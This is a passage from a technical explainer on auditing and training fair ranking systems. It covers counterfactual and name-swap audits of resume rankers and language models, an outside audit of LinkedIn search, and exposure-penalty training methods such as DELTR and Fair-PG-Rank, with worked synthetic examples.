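With equal weights in the synthetic dataset, a minority item that scores 2 has a true relevance of 3.5 on average, while a majority item with the same score has a true relevance of exactly 2. The test result is therefore about 1.5, and it falls to about zero without x₂.

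Economists have long used similar comparisons to detect discrimination, following Gary Becker's work in 1957. They compare people who only just qualify, because a comparison of everyone selected also reflects how far above the cutoff each group's members are. It also matters that paired items come from the same query, because a ranker's scores can be right on average for each group across all queries but biased within them, as in a case Korevaar and colleagues describe.

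The team has to choose ε, the largest score difference allowed within a pair. A larger ε gives more pairs but includes some whose scores are too far apart to count as tied. Korevaar and colleagues recommend sorting pairs by score difference and using only as many of the closest pairs as are needed for enough statistical power. Because clicks also depend on position, they suggest using click data only from adjacent items. The margin of error also has to account for items that appear in more than one pair.

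They tried the test on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, with genres as the groups. Documentaries received ratings 0.278 stars higher than other films with nearly the same score. Raising every documentary's score by a third of a standard deviation reduced the gap to 0.006 stars, and nDCG barely changed, from 0.9590 to 0.9592. Correcting the scores to match average ratings within each genre left a gap of 0.066 stars.

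The test can show that a ranker undervalues a group, but not which feature is responsible. It can also miss the damage from noise. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that only one group's scores are noisy. If the ranker uses best estimates, people with the same estimate are equally good on average in both groups. The test then finds nothing, even though most of the noisy group's strongest members miss the cut. If the ranker uses raw scores, the test shows that the noisy group is overvalued near the top, even though some of its strongest members still miss the cut.

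### Changing only the group signal

An auditor can also edit an item so that only the signal of group membership changes, then rank it again. Economists have tested employers this way by sending them matched résumés under different names. The method is good at detecting whether a ranker responds to a name or another group signal, but it can miss a corrupted feature. The synthetic ranker uses only x₁ and x₂, so changing an item's group has no effect on its score, and the ranker would pass the test while giving the minority 66% of the majority's exposure. Similarly, changing the name on an application does not correct a past salary that was unfairly low.

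Ferrara's thesis includes a test for rankings whose scoring formula is secret. The test checks whether the order still depends on group after accounting for the visible features. It also treats the recorded features as correct, so the synthetic ranker would pass again.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit of this kind at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models wrote 100 résumés with no group signals, then made versions that signaled characteristics such as sex, age or disability. A ranker compared each version with job descriptions, and the researchers measured changes in scores, in ranks and in who made the shortlist. Scores and shortlists stayed within their limits for every version. Changes in rank and in nDCG were sometimes borderline, but one borderline result came from the neutral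 résumés, so group signals don't explain all of the instability.

The researchers also warn that a language model might change a candidate's apparent qualifications while adding the group signal. They therefore had the models write the neutral résumés first and told them to preserve the qualifications when adding signals.

### What the data cannot settle

All six tests could give the same results for a ranker that places the minority correctly. Suppose minority items really had no x₂, so their true relevance was just x₁, and biased judges had added a random amount between 0 and 3 to each minority item's label. The recorded features and labels would be identical to those in the synthetic dataset, so no calculation on these data can show whether the feature or the labels are corrupted.

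A team needs information from outside the data to settle the question. It might have good reason to trust the labels, for instance because experts assigned them after seeing complete applications. Or it could check the feature directly by finding the true values for a random sample of minority items. Shevchuk and colleagues make the related point that no statistical test can separate bias from signal in a proxy until someone has decided what the ranker is supposed to measure.

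Errors are also harder to detect in small groups. In the synthetic dataset, the regression's errors for minority items have a standard deviation of 0.87. With 20 minority items, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.54 points. It has the same chance of detecting an error of 0.17 points with 200 items, or 0.05 points with 2,000. The actual error of 0.75 is easy to find, but a more typical one might not be. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for the range in which a group is too small for a test to reveal unfairness. If a test finds no error in that range, that isn't evidence that the feature is sound.

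Running many tests creates the opposite risk. If a team checks 50 sound features at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect two or three false alarms. Statistical corrections reduce these but also make real faults harder to detect, so it is sensible to decide in advance which features matter most.

### Rankers based on language models

A language model reads a résumé as text, so there are no named columns to compare or remove. Auditors can still delete passages or compare the model's scores with trusted labels. Most of the recent audits instead change the candidate's name, which tests whether the model responds to group signals but gives little evidence about whether the résumés understate anyone's merit.

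The results have varied a lot. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found significant demographic bias in several language models and concluded that a model designed for hiring can be both fairer and more accurate. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The model had to decide whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen.

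GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or one that favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general change between generations.

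In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Qwen3.5-397B, which was in both audits, favored Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. In Vohra and Ravikiran's, the five models together showed a hiring gap of only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The two audits used different profiles, names and prompts, so it is unclear which explains the difference.

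Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their own method by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 positions but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. The models always ranked candidates as tied when they differed only in name or only in a hobby. A change of wording appeared to reverse the racial gap by 0.32 points, but only because the groups had been given different applications. On shared applications, the effect was 0.01.

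In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) show that the response format can affect whether a disparity appears. They wrote 620 résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. When they forced nine models to choose between two résumés, minority candidates in one comparison appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, seven of the models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the apparent disparity disappeared. When the models scored résumés individually, the difference between groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

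The models still identified the candidates' intended group 76% of the time overall, and 100% of the time when the hints were explicit, even though the résumés listed the same languages. Removing names and similar fields therefore does not make a language-model ranker blind to group.

Names are also an imprecise signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles for Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, cautions that names suggest social class as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. Auditors should therefore use several signals. They should also allow ties, vary the order of candidates and plant a known disparity to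 check that they can find it.

### An outside audit of LinkedIn

Outsiders usually have less information. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) studied the tool recruiters use to search for candidates on LinkedIn. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates across 78 queries and inferred each candidate's sex from their first name. These inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time.

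In nearly every search for a specific job, women made up a smaller share of the top 25 results than of all the candidates returned. The gap had mostly disappeared by about position 100. Women near the top were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out when the researchers repeated a search on later days.

In 2019, LinkedIn reported that it reordered results so that each group's share of the top positions matched its share of the candidates. This raised the worst-represented group from 77% to about 99% of its expected share of the top 100, on average. Behzad and colleagues found significantly larger shortfalls in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rule LinkedIn described would keep every group within one candidate of its expected number at any position, so the system has probably changed or does not follow the rule exactly.

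The audit cannot show whether a corrupted feature is responsible for the gap. The researchers had no access to the features, scores or hiring outcomes, and a group's share of the candidates does not measure its merit. LinkedIn's scores also combine a candidate's estimated suitability with the estimated chance of a reply, so a real difference in reply rates could produce a similar gap.

Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles for a controlled test, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult. They have asked the company for test accounts that real recruiters would not see. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company said it would explore audits by vetted outside experts.

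## Training a ranker with a penalty on unequal exposure

If the relevance labels are sound, a team can use them during training to compensate for a corrupted feature. The team adds a penalty that grows with the disparity, which measures how far the groups' exposure departs from a chosen fairness rule. Training then lowers the weight of any feature that widens the disparity, unless the feature improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. The team doesn't need to know which feature is at fault, but it has to choose the fairness rule, and some rules leave many of the affected lists uncorrected.

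### Two ways to measure disparity

The simpler rule is that both groups should get the same average exposure. Zehlike and colleagues use it in their training method, DELTR (Disparate Exposure in Learning to Rank). The disparity for one query is

max(0, E₀ − E₁)²

where E₁ is the average exposure of the protected group, the one the team is concerned about, and E₀ is the average exposure of everyone else. The formula gives zero whenever the protected group has at least as much exposure as the others. To keep the calculation simple, DELTR counts only the top position, so an item's exposure is just its probability of coming first.

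This rule does not account for merit, so the penalty pushes the protected group's members up until the averages match, even if they really are less relevant to a query. Zehlike and colleagues consider this appropriate when the aim is to correct a historical disadvantage, but it does more than undo a measurement error.

Singh and Joachims instead want exposure to be proportional to merit. For each query, they work out which group has the higher average merit according to the labels. Calling that group H and the other group L, the disparity is

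max(0, exposure of H / merit of H − exposure of L / merit of L)

with all four quantities averaged over the group's members. They also define a version for individuals, which averages the same expression over all pairs of items, with the item of higher merit in the place of H.

The formula is one-sided because exact proportionality is often impossible. Suppose one item in a list of ten has a relevance of 1 and the other nine have 0.01. Those nine should each get 1% of the first item's exposure, but even with the first item on top, they fill positions 2 to 10, where the average weight is 0.39. A two-sided rule would count this as a violation that no ordering can fix. Singh and Joachims therefore penalize a list only when the group with more merit gets more than its share. They leave the opposite case to the accuracy part of the objective, which already rewards placing relevant items near the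 top.

### Lists that the merit-based penalty misses

That division of labor fails when a corrupted feature hides a group's merit. Suppose a ranker puts the eight majority items in positions 1 to 8, where exposure averages 0.494, and the two minority items in positions 9 and 10, where it averages 0.295. The table gives the disparity for two possible sets of true merits.

| Measure | Minority merit 2.9, majority 3.1 | Minority merit 3.1, majority 2.9 |
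|---|---|---|
| DELTR (squared gap in the probability of coming first) | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Singh and Joachims (direction depends on merit) | 0.058 | 0 |
| Merit-based, but always protecting the minority | 0.058 | 0.075 |

In the second column of figures, the minority deserves more exposure than the majority and gets 40% less, yet Singh and Joachims' measure is zero. The minority is now group H, and the measure is above zero only when H gets too much exposure. The accuracy term doesn't help either, because the ranker can't infer merit that the recorded features leave out.

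In the synthetic dataset, this affects about half the lists, because true relevance has the same symmetric distribution in both groups (ignoring the cap) and the minority is as likely as not to have the higher average. The penalty still works, because the other lists push down the weight on x₂ and the ranker uses the same weights for every list. It would work much less well if one group had the higher average relevance in most lists and the corrupted feature hid this. The penalty would then be zero nearly all the time, even though that group would be losing the most.

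A NeurIPS reviewer of Singh and Joachims' paper questioned this choice. The reviewer thought the direction should depend on group identity and reflect historical patterns of bias, and called the measure "more of a 'diversity' metric" than a fairness metric. Singh and Joachims replied, again, that two-sided rules can be impossible to satisfy. They said they wanted a measure that applies broadly, including to sellers in a marketplace, where there may be no historically disadvantaged group. They added that their algorithm can train on a measure with a fixed direction just as easily.

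The reviewer's version seems better for a corrupted feature. A team that has compared prediction errors by group already knows which group the ranker underrates, so it can set the penalty's direction in advance, as in the last row of the table.

DELTR's measure has no such gap, but it is crude in another way. When a fixed ordering puts a majority item first, its value is 0.016 whether the minority items are in positions 2 and 3 or positions 9 and 10.

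Dividing by merit also causes a problem when nobody in a group is relevant to the query, because the group's merit is then zero. Singh and Joachims' individual measure skips pairs that include an item with zero merit. For groups, it makes sense to set the disparity to zero, which is the value the formula approaches as the merit of L shrinks.

### The objective in Fair-PG-Rank

Singh and Joachims call their training algorithm Fair-PG-Rank, where PG stands for policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. It looks for the ranker that maximizes

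average utility − λ × average disparity

over the training queries. Utility is the expected nDCG, and the penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy training will give up for less disparity. With λ = 1, removing a disparity of 0.058 from a list is worth a loss of up to 0.058 in that list's nDCG. With λ = 10, it is worth up to 0.58.

A value of λ that suits one dataset may not suit another. If a team changed its relevance scale from 0–5 to 0–10, every merit would double and every disparity would halve, so λ would need to double to have the same effect.

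### Random orderings

Sorting by score makes a ranker hard to train with gradients, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two items. As a result, nDCG and exposure either stay constant or jump, which gives no useful gradient. Fair-PG-Rank instead trains a stochastic ranker, whose expected nDCG and exposure change smoothly with the weights.

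It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the list from the top. Each remaining item is chosen for the next position with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. As a result, the probability that one item ranks above another depends only on the difference between their scores:

1 / (1 + e^−(difference))

The two equally relevant items from before are a majority item with features (1.2, 2.4) and a minority item with features (1.2, 0). If both weights are 1, the scores are 3.6 and 1.2, and the majority item ranks higher 92% of the time. Lowering only the weight on x₂ to 0.5 reduces that to 77%, and lowering it to zero reduces it to 50%.

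Halving both weights also gives 77%. The ranker then relies on x₂ as much as before relative to x₁, but its orderings are more random. So a ranker can reduce the disparity either by discounting the corrupted feature or by adding randomness. A completely random ordering gives everyone the same exposure, so its disparity is zero under both rules, whatever the merits. The accuracy term limits the randomness. In Singh and Joachims' experiment on the synthetic data, a larger λ both discounted the corrupted feature and added randomness.

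If a team draws a new ordering from the trained ranker for every search, it gets the exposure it trained for. Sorting by score instead loses all the improvement that came from randomness and keeps only the part that came from discounting x₂. With both weights at 0.5, sorting would put the majority item first every time.

### Estimating the gradient

Training needs the gradient of the objective, which is how much the objective changes when each weight changes slightly. An exact calculation would have to go through every possible ordering, and ten items have 3,628,800 of them. Fair-PG-Rank draws a small sample of orderings instead and applies an identity known as the log-derivative trick:

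gradient of the expected value = average of (value of the ordering × gradient of the log of its probability)

The value can be the ordering's nDCG, which gives the gradient of the utility. It can also be the difference between the groups' exposure per unit of merit in that ordering, which gives the gradient of the disparity. When the estimated disparity for a query is zero, the penalty contributes nothing to that update.

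In the two-item example, both items have a relevance of 3.6, so nDCG is the same in either order and changing the ranker's weights can't improve it. The position weights are 1 and 0.63. Their difference of 0.37, divided by the merit of 3.6, is 0.10. The value is positive when the majority item is first and negative when the minority item is.

With both weights at 1, a small increase in the weight on x₂ raises the log-probability of the first order at a rate of 0.20 and lowers that of the second at a rate of 2.20. Multiplying each rate of change by its order's value gives 0.02 for the first order and 0.23 for the second. Weighted by how often the two orders occur (92% and 8%), the average is 0.0375. Because this is positive, a higher weight on x₂ increases the disparity, so the update lowers the weight in proportion to λ. The gradient for x₁ is zero because the two items have the same x₁.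 Over many lists, the penalty reduces the ranker's dependence on x₂ in this way, even though nobody has marked x₂ as corrupted.

The example also shows why the estimates are noisy. The minority item comes first in only about one draw in twelve, yet those draws supply half of the gradient. With ten sampled orderings, there is a 42% chance that none of them puts the minority item first, in which case the estimate is about 0.02 instead of 0.0375.

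Singh and Joachims add two standard refinements. One is to subtract a baseline, the query's average nDCG, from each ordering's nDCG. Because nDCG is never negative, the raw formula raises the probability of every sampled ordering, good or bad. Only the differences between these increases distinguish better orderings from worse ones. Subtracting the average makes above-average orderings more likely and below-average ones less likely. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

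The other is an entropy term, a small bonus for keeping the scores' probabilities spread out, which stops the ranker from settling too early on one ordering. The entropy term also makes exposure more equal, so measuring the penalty's own effect requires a comparison with a ranker that has λ = 0 and the same entropy term.

### The training loop

The whole algorithm repeats a few steps:

1. Pick a training query and score its items with the current weights.
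2. Draw a sample of orderings from the Plackett–Luce model.
3. Calculate the nDCG and each group's exposure in every sampled ordering.
4. Estimate the gradient of the utility and subtract λ times the gradient of the disparity.
5. Move the weights a small step in that direction.

Training stops when results on a separate set of validation queries no longer improve. The team then repeats the training with other values of λ, records the nDCG and disparity for each, and picks a compromise between the two. On a dataset of German loan applicants, Singh and Joachims used values of λ from 0 to 25 and samples of 25 orderings. On a much larger web search dataset from Yahoo, they used samples of 10 orderings.

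Another of Singh and Joachims' reviewers argued that a designer would rather state the largest acceptable disparity than guess at a weight. Singh and Joachims replied that an outer search could find the λ that meets a given limit, as is common for other training settings. Such a search would work, but it multiplies the amount of training, and several later methods are attempts to avoid this.

The sampling approach doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much by itself. With no penalty, a linear ranker trained this way had an nDCG of 0.761 over the top ten results on the Yahoo data, against 0.759 for RankSVM. A small neural network reached 0.771. A ranker built from decision trees scored higher, at 0.790, but Fair-PG-Rank can't train one because it requires a differentiable scoring function. This is a limitation for teams that use LightGBM or XGBoost.

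### What data each stage needs

To calculate the penalty, a team needs a relevance label and a group for each training item, plus an estimate of how much attention each position gets. After training, the ranker uses only the features. A job site could therefore collect applicants' sex or race for a research sample, train on it, and never supply that information to the live system. But without group information, the live system can't detect when a particular list treats one group badly, so it can't correct that list.

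Zehlike and colleagues think that acting during training is also legally safer in the United States than post-processing, which reorders a finished ranking to meet a fairness rule. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' test on which White candidates did much better than Black candidates, and the Court ruled that this discriminated against the White candidates. The Court also said that employers may consider a test's racial impact while designing it, and Zehlike and colleagues compare training a ranker to designing a test. The comparison is reasonable, but the case was about an employer discarding exam results, so it doesn't settle whether the same reasoning applies to rankers.

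### DELTR's loss

Zehlike and colleagues built DELTR on ListNet, an established ranking method. ListNet turns the relevance labels into probabilities of coming first, does the same with the ranker's scores, and trains the ranker to make the two sets of probabilities match. DELTR minimizes

ListNet's loss + λ × max(0, E₀ − E₁)²

Zehlike and colleagues write γ for the penalty weight. In DELTR, an item's probability of coming first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores in the list. This probability has an exact gradient, so DELTR doesn't need to sample orderings. Each update takes less computation and is less noisy than in Fair-PG-Rank.

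DELTR measures exposure by the probability of coming first, which can be a poor guide to exposure over the whole list. Suppose eight majority items score 3 and two minority items score 1.5, the average scores in the synthetic dataset when both weights are 1. Each minority item is 22% as likely to come first as each majority item, but its expected exposure over the whole list is 72% of a majority item's. DELTR's measure makes the gap look much wider than it is, so a team that used it to choose λ might give up more accuracy than necessary.

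Squaring also makes the penalty's gradient shrink as the gap narrows, reaching zero when the gap does. So if a corrupted feature improves accuracy at all, training will stop slightly short of equality, however large λ is. Singh and Joachims' measure isn't squared, so its gradient stays roughly constant until the disparity reaches zero, and a large enough λ can eliminate the disparity completely.

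The squared gap is also tiny in long lists, which explains why Zehlike and colleagues used penalty weights from 3,000 to 200,000. In one of their experiments, each list had 200 people, so the average probability of coming first was 0.005. A gap of 0.005 squares to 0.000025. Multiplying that by 200,000 gives 5, about as large as the ListNet loss for an untrained ranker on such a list.

### Less noisy gradients

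Later work has tried to make these methods more stable, focus them on the part of the list that matters, or give the team direct control over the disparity. To improve stability, Oosterhuis and colleagues' 2026 method first estimates each item's exposure and its gradient, then passes both to whatever loss the team has chosen. The software does the remaining calculations, so a fairness measure takes about three lines of code.

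They reduce the noise by getting more information from each sampled ordering. For third place, for example, a plain estimate uses only which item came third in the sample. Their estimate keeps the sample's first two items fixed and calculates the exact probability that each remaining item comes third. They also use each item's average exposure in the other samples as its baseline.

On a public web search dataset, with 100 sampled orderings per update, the method reached an nDCG of 0.4815 over the top ten results, against 0.4788 for the best alternative. It needed about a third as many passes through the data. For the fairness losses tested, its final results were about the same as a simpler estimator's, so its main benefit there is convenience.

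An addendum to the paper reports a mistake in the gradient formula used to produce those results. The formula left out the case where an item doesn't appear in the top ten, and Oosterhuis and colleagues had no time to rerun the experiments with the corrected version. The original formula is still correct when the ranker orders the whole list, as in the ten-item example, because every item then gets a position.

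Two of their other findings don't depend on the faulty formula. First, adding a baseline greatly improved every estimator they tried it on. Second, PL-Rank, an earlier and very fast algorithm by Oosterhuis, became unstable in long training runs. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy began to fall sharply within 250 passes through the data. Most earlier tests were too short to reveal the problem.

The number of orderings sampled per update also mattered. With the simpler estimator, one fairness loss fell from 54.7 with 2 samples to 32.7 with 10 and 28.2 with 100, but only to 27.4 with 1,000. The lists in that dataset average 125 items, and shorter lists may need fewer samples. On the graphics processors used in the experiment, 100 samples took no longer than 2, so there is little reason to use a very small sample.

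### Counting only the top of the list

Average exposure over a whole list can be misleading if nobody looks past the first page. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, penalize only the exposure gap among the first K items:

½ × (T₁ − T₀)²

Here T₁ and T₀ are the two groups' average exposures after setting the exposure of every item outside the top K to zero. As in DELTR, exposure is the probability of coming first. The penalty doesn't depend on merit and, unlike DELTR's, is two-sided, so it also pushes the minority down if the minority gets more exposure than the majority.

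An item is either in the top K or not, so this condition again has no useful gradient for training. Zhang and colleagues estimate the score of the item just below the cutoff and replace the yes-or-no condition with a smooth curve around that score. They keep running averages of this score and the other totals in the formula, so each update needs only a sample of the items. This makes the method practical for catalogs with thousands of items, where sorting everything at each step would be slow.

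They tested their method on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, with groups such as horror films and films from before 1990. At the same level of disparity in the top 50, 100 or 200, it generally had a higher nDCG than DELTR and several other methods. Part of that advantage is expected, because the method trains on the measure used in the comparison.

The method needs more tuning, with ten settings besides the penalty weight, which ranged from zero to a billion in the experiments. It also handles only two groups. Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where small changes to the model's weights no longer improve the combined objective. This is weaker than the theoretical guarantee of fairness they say the method has, because the disparity that remains at that point still depends on the penalty weight.

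They also mention that, in practice, they ignore how a change in the weights would alter which items are in the top K. As a result, an item far below the cut gets almost no direct push upwards. This could be a problem when a corrupted feature keeps nearly all of a group out of the top K, because few of the group's members would be close enough to benefit.

### Adjusting the penalty weight during training

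A team that knows the most disparity it can accept, δ, can have λ set automatically during training. The usual method raises λ whenever the measured disparity is above δ and lowers it when the disparity is below δ. This takes one training run instead of a search over many values of λ.

Each measurement of unequal exposure is noisy because it comes from a small batch of queries. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* that these errors accumulate in λ, the weight on the penalty. Some methods raise λ only when a limit is violated, which keeps out noise from limits the model already meets. But λ can then never decrease, even after the violation has ended.

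Liu and colleagues keep two numbers instead of one. The stored weight u changes slowly, while the weight that the ranker trains with responds to the latest batch:

applied weight = max(0, u + ρ × (disparity − δ))

After each batch, u moves a fraction of the way towards the applied weight. Suppose u is 2, ρ is 10 and δ is 0.02. A batch with an unusually high disparity of 0.12 gives an applied weight of 3. If the fraction is one tenth, u rises only to 2.1. If the next batch has no disparity, the applied weight drops to 1.9 and u to 2.08. A single odd batch therefore has a limited effect, and u can still fall when the disparity stays low.

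In experiments that included a neural ranker with a fairness limit, Liu and colleagues report competitive performance, with steadier weights and better control of violations than standard updates gave. Their proofs cover only convex problems with linear limits, which excludes training a stochastic ranker. Even in the cases they cover, some error remains if the batch size is fixed. The general bound on this error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving the bound takes batches four times as large.

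The limit also applies to the average over all queries. A ranker could meet it while a few searches remained very unequal.

### A limit for every query

In *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021) object to penalties partly on the grounds that averaging lets a disparity in favor of one group in some queries cancel out a disparity in favor of the other group elsewhere. That can't happen with DELTR's measure or Singh and Joachims', because neither is ever negative for a single query, but an average can still hide a few bad lists among many good ones. Kotary and colleagues also found that disparity varied erratically with λ in DELTR and another penalty method, so a larger λ did not reliably produce a fairer ranker.

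Their alternative builds the limit into the ranker. A neural network predicts each item's relevance. An optimization step then assigns each item a probability of taking each position, maximizing predicted DCG while keeping every group's average exposure within δ of the overall average. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For ten items, the solution is a table of 100 probabilities, which the system can convert into a lottery over at most 82 orderings.

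Training reduces the gap in DCG between the ranking produced from the network's predictions and the best allowed ranking under the true labels. Each update approximates the gradient by solving the linear program twice.

In tests on loan applicants and web pages, with 20 items per list, the method stayed within the limit for every query. It also had a higher DCG than the two penalty methods. Kotary and colleagues suggest the tasks may have been fairly easy, since the DCG was close to the maximum possible. The method can handle more than two groups, and they tested it with up to seven.

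This control requires the system to solve a linear program for every search, even after training, and the solving time grows with the length of the list. The system also needs each item's group label during the search, so operators who need a group-blind ranker can't use this control.

The method also handles a corrupted feature differently. The optimization step equalizes exposure regardless of the predicted scores, so training does little to reduce the network's reliance on the feature. In the synthetic example, the network could keep the full weight on x₂ and order the majority items perfectly, while the linear program moved the minority items up. That would preserve more accuracy than discounting x₂ does. But the minority items would still be ordered by x₁ alone, and the original disparity would return in full if someone later removed the exposure limit or the group data.

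## Testing whether the ranker discounted the corrupted feature

A completely random ranking has zero disparity, so a lower disparity after training with a penalty doesn't show that the ranker discounted the corrupted feature. Singh and Joachims' experiment on the synthetic dataset is still the most direct evidence that the method can train a ranker to discount such a feature, but two of its comparisons are weaker than they look.

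### The 2019 experiment

Singh and Joachims trained their linear ranker, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with penalty weights (λ) of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 25. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, lists correct relevance among Fair-PG-Rank's assumptions. The synthetic labels meet that assumption, so the experiment tested the method under favorable conditions.

With a small λ, the two weights were roughly equal. As λ rose, θ₁ became much larger than θ₂, and the orderings became more random. If the weights are plotted as an arrow from (0, 0) to (θ₁, θ₂), the arrow's direction shows how much the ranker relies on x₂ relative to x₁, and a shorter arrow means more random orderings. The paper gives the learned weights only as points on such a plot and doesn't show how much of the fall in disparity came from each change.

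Some of the added randomness is unrelated to x₂. Suppose a ranker ignores x₂, and the two minority items in a list happen to have the highest x₁. Their true relevance averages 4.2, and the majority's averages 2.9. Sorting by score puts the minority items in the top two positions, where exposure averages 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the majority. They get 2.2 times the exposure for 1.4 times the merit, so the disparity is 0.07. This happens because attention drops steeply down the list, as in the example of the ten job candidates. A large λ therefore pushes a ranker towards randomness even if every feature is sound.

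### Telling discounting from randomness

The table compares three rankers that training on the synthetic data could produce. "Drawn" means the system samples orderings from the Plackett–Luce model, and "sorted" means it lists items from highest score to lowest. The table's values are new calculations for random pairs of items and again ignore the cap on relevance.

| Ranker | Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Minority item outranks majority item, drawn | Same, sorted | Majority pairs in the right order, drawn | Same, sorted |
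|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 2 | 20% | 17% | 86% | 100% |
| Discounted | 2, 0.5 | 41% | 39% | 75% | 83% |
| Randomized | 0.26, 0.26 | 41% | 17% | 59% | 100% |

Since the two groups are equally relevant on average, a minority item should outrank a majority item half the time. The discounted and randomized rankers come equally close to this rate when the system samples its orderings. But the randomized ranker orders majority pairs only slightly better than chance, and its improvement disappears when the system sorts by score instead.

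The simplest check is the ratio of the weights, θ₂/θ₁, which is 0.25 for the discounted ranker and 1 for the other two. If the features have different scales, the team should first multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation. A neural network or a set of decision trees has no such pair of weights.

For those models, a team can shuffle the suspect feature across all items and measure how much the minority gains. The team has to use sorted lists, because drawn orderings don't separate the discounted ranker from the randomized one. Shuffling x₂ raises the minority item's chance to 50% under all three rankers. With drawn orderings, that is a gain of 9 percentage points for both the discounted and randomized rankers. With sorted lists, the gain is 11 points for the discounted ranker and 33 for both the randomized and original rankers.

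Training usually both discounts the corrupted feature and makes the rankings more random, as it did in Singh and Joachims' experiment. To measure each effect, a team can compare the trained ranker with one that is equally random but keeps the old weight ratio. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) describes a convenient way to build the comparison ranker by keeping an existing ranker's scores and varying a single parameter that controls how random the orderings are. When that parameter makes all orderings equally likely, the paper's measure of exposure disparity is at its lowest.

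For example, suppose the penalty changes the weights from (2, 2) to (1, 0.25). When the ranker samples its orderings, a minority item's chance of outranking a majority item rises from 20% to 43%. Weights of (0.73, 0.73) keep the old ratio but give the majority items the same spread of scores as (1, 0.25), which makes the orderings about equally random. Under those weights, the chance is 29%. So about 9 points of the 23-point rise come from added randomness and 14 from discounting x₂. For a model without readable weights, the team can make the same comparison by scaling down the old ranker's scores until its orderings vary as much as the new ranker's.

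Singh and Joachims report only the weights. θ₁ ended up much larger than θ₂, which shows that the ranker discounted x₂, but not how much fairer the lists became as a result.

### Why DELTR had little effect

Singh and Joachims compared Fair-PG-Rank with two other methods on the same data. One, DELTR, penalizes the squared gap between the groups' average chances of being ranked first. They raised its penalty weight as high as a million and found little effect on their own disparity measure. They attribute this to DELTR's measure, which they call a heuristic.

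The mismatch between the two measures probably isn't the whole explanation. Equal exposure counts as zero disparity under both, so a penalty strong enough to equalize exposure should have lowered Singh and Joachims' measure too. A weight of a million is very strong here, because it turns the squared gap of 0.016 from the earlier example into a penalty of about 16,000, while ListNet's loss for an untrained ranker on ten items is about 2.3.

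One possible reason is that DELTR shrank both weights. That makes the items' chances of coming first more equal and so lowers DELTR's penalty, but it leaves the sorted order unchanged, as with the randomized ranker in the table. In their appendix, Singh and Joachims report that they tried a range of learning rates for DELTR, but not whether they then sorted items by its scores or drew orderings at random. The paper also doesn't give DELTR's learned weights. We therefore can't tell from this result whether DELTR can discount a corrupted feature.

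### Why post-processing made things worse

For the other baseline, post-processing, Singh and Joachims fitted a linear regression to the training items and used it to estimate the relevance of the test items. A linear program then used these estimates to calculate each item's probability of taking each position, with a penalty on disparity that was also based on the estimates. As λ rose, the rankings became less fair when judged by the true relevances. Singh and Joachims conclude that this happened because the estimates rely on the corrupted x₂.

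The estimates are misleading because the two groups are equally relevant, yet the pooled regression's predictions average 2.25 for the minority and 3.19 for the majority. A program that allocates exposure in proportion to estimated merit will therefore set the minority's target at 71% of the majority's exposure. Sorting by the regression's predictions already gives the minority about 71%, so on average there is nothing for the program to correct.

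That explains why post-processing didn't help, but not why a stronger penalty did harm. The cause may be a reversed inequality. Singh and Joachims' disparity measure limits the exposure of the group with more merit. The inequality printed in their appendix limits the exposure of the group with less merit instead:

(exposure of H / merit of H) − (exposure of L / merit of L) ≥ −ξ

As before, H is the group with more merit and L the group with less. ξ is the disparity that the program penalizes. To match the measure, the left side should be at most ξ.

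The table shows how much this matters in two lists of eight majority and two minority items. The estimated merits are the regression's averages, and the true merits are 3.1 for the majority and 2.9 for the minority. Both versions of the rule are fully enforced.

| Minority's positions at the start | True disparity at the start | After the rule that matches the measure | After the rule as printed |
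|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.058 |

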